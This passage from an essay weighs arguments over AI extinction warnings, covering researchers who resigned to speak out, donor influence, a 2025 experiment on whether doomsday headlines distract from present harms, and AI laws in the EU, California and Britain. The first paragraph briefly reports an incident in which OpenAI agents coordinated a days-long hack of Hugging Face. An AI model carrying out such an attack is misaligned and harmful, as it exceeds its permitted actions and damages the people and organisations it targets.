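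Crary does dispute the facts. She doubts that language models will become agents, because an agent must be able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But software can do serious damage without agency in her sense. Coefficient mentions an incident in which OpenAI agents coordinated a days-long hack of the AI company Hugging Face. Crary also observes that the industry's leaders have moved from warning about AI towards accelerationism during Trump's second term, which raises a difficulty for her own argument. If they can drop the warnings and keep building, they hardly needed longtermism to justify themselves.

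Some of the people who warn about AI have given up money or standing to do it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later withdrew the threat to his shares. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and other crises. Billionaire investors in OpenAI or Anthropic do not seem to have gained anything from these actions.

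Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, is an academic who came to the subject late and founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build safer systems. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among its first donors. Bengio had already signed public warnings about extinction two years before LawZero opened, so their money can't explain his opinion, but it does help him act on it. Donors probably usually influence the debate by choosing among people who already agree with them, so they rarely need to change anyone's mind.

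### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". By then, according to *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, existential risk had come up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. Attention and money are limited, so it is reasonable to suspect that one risk gains them at another's expense.

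The best test of whether this happens to public opinion is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They assigned people to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

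As expected, the doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed compared with the control group. The last column adjusts for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is usually considered unlikely to be due to chance.

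| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

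Only one of the seven results suggests that doomsday headlines distract people from AI's immediate harms. In the second experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The third experiment, which had more participants, found no such fall. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, a cautious claim that fits the data.

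The experiments measured opinions once, straight after people had read a few headlines, so they don't show what years of such coverage would do. People answering a survey can also rate their worry about both bias and extinction nine out of ten, while a foundation with a fixed budget or a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Gebru's complaint was mainly about research money, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study.

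Talk of extinction is a weak way to steer the public in any case. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about extinction moved them less than those about closer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Several of these researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work.

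Lawmakers have not had to choose between present harms and long-term risks as strictly as donors do. The European Union's AI Act restricts the use of AI in hiring and also puts duties on the makers of the most powerful models. California passed a law on catastrophic risks in September 2025 and another on children's use of companion chatbots two weeks later. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works mainly on present harms, says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level AI the sole focus.

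Britain is a better example for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias. Ministers cited national security and crime, so the decision had little to do with longtermism, but bias research still lost a place on the government's agenda.
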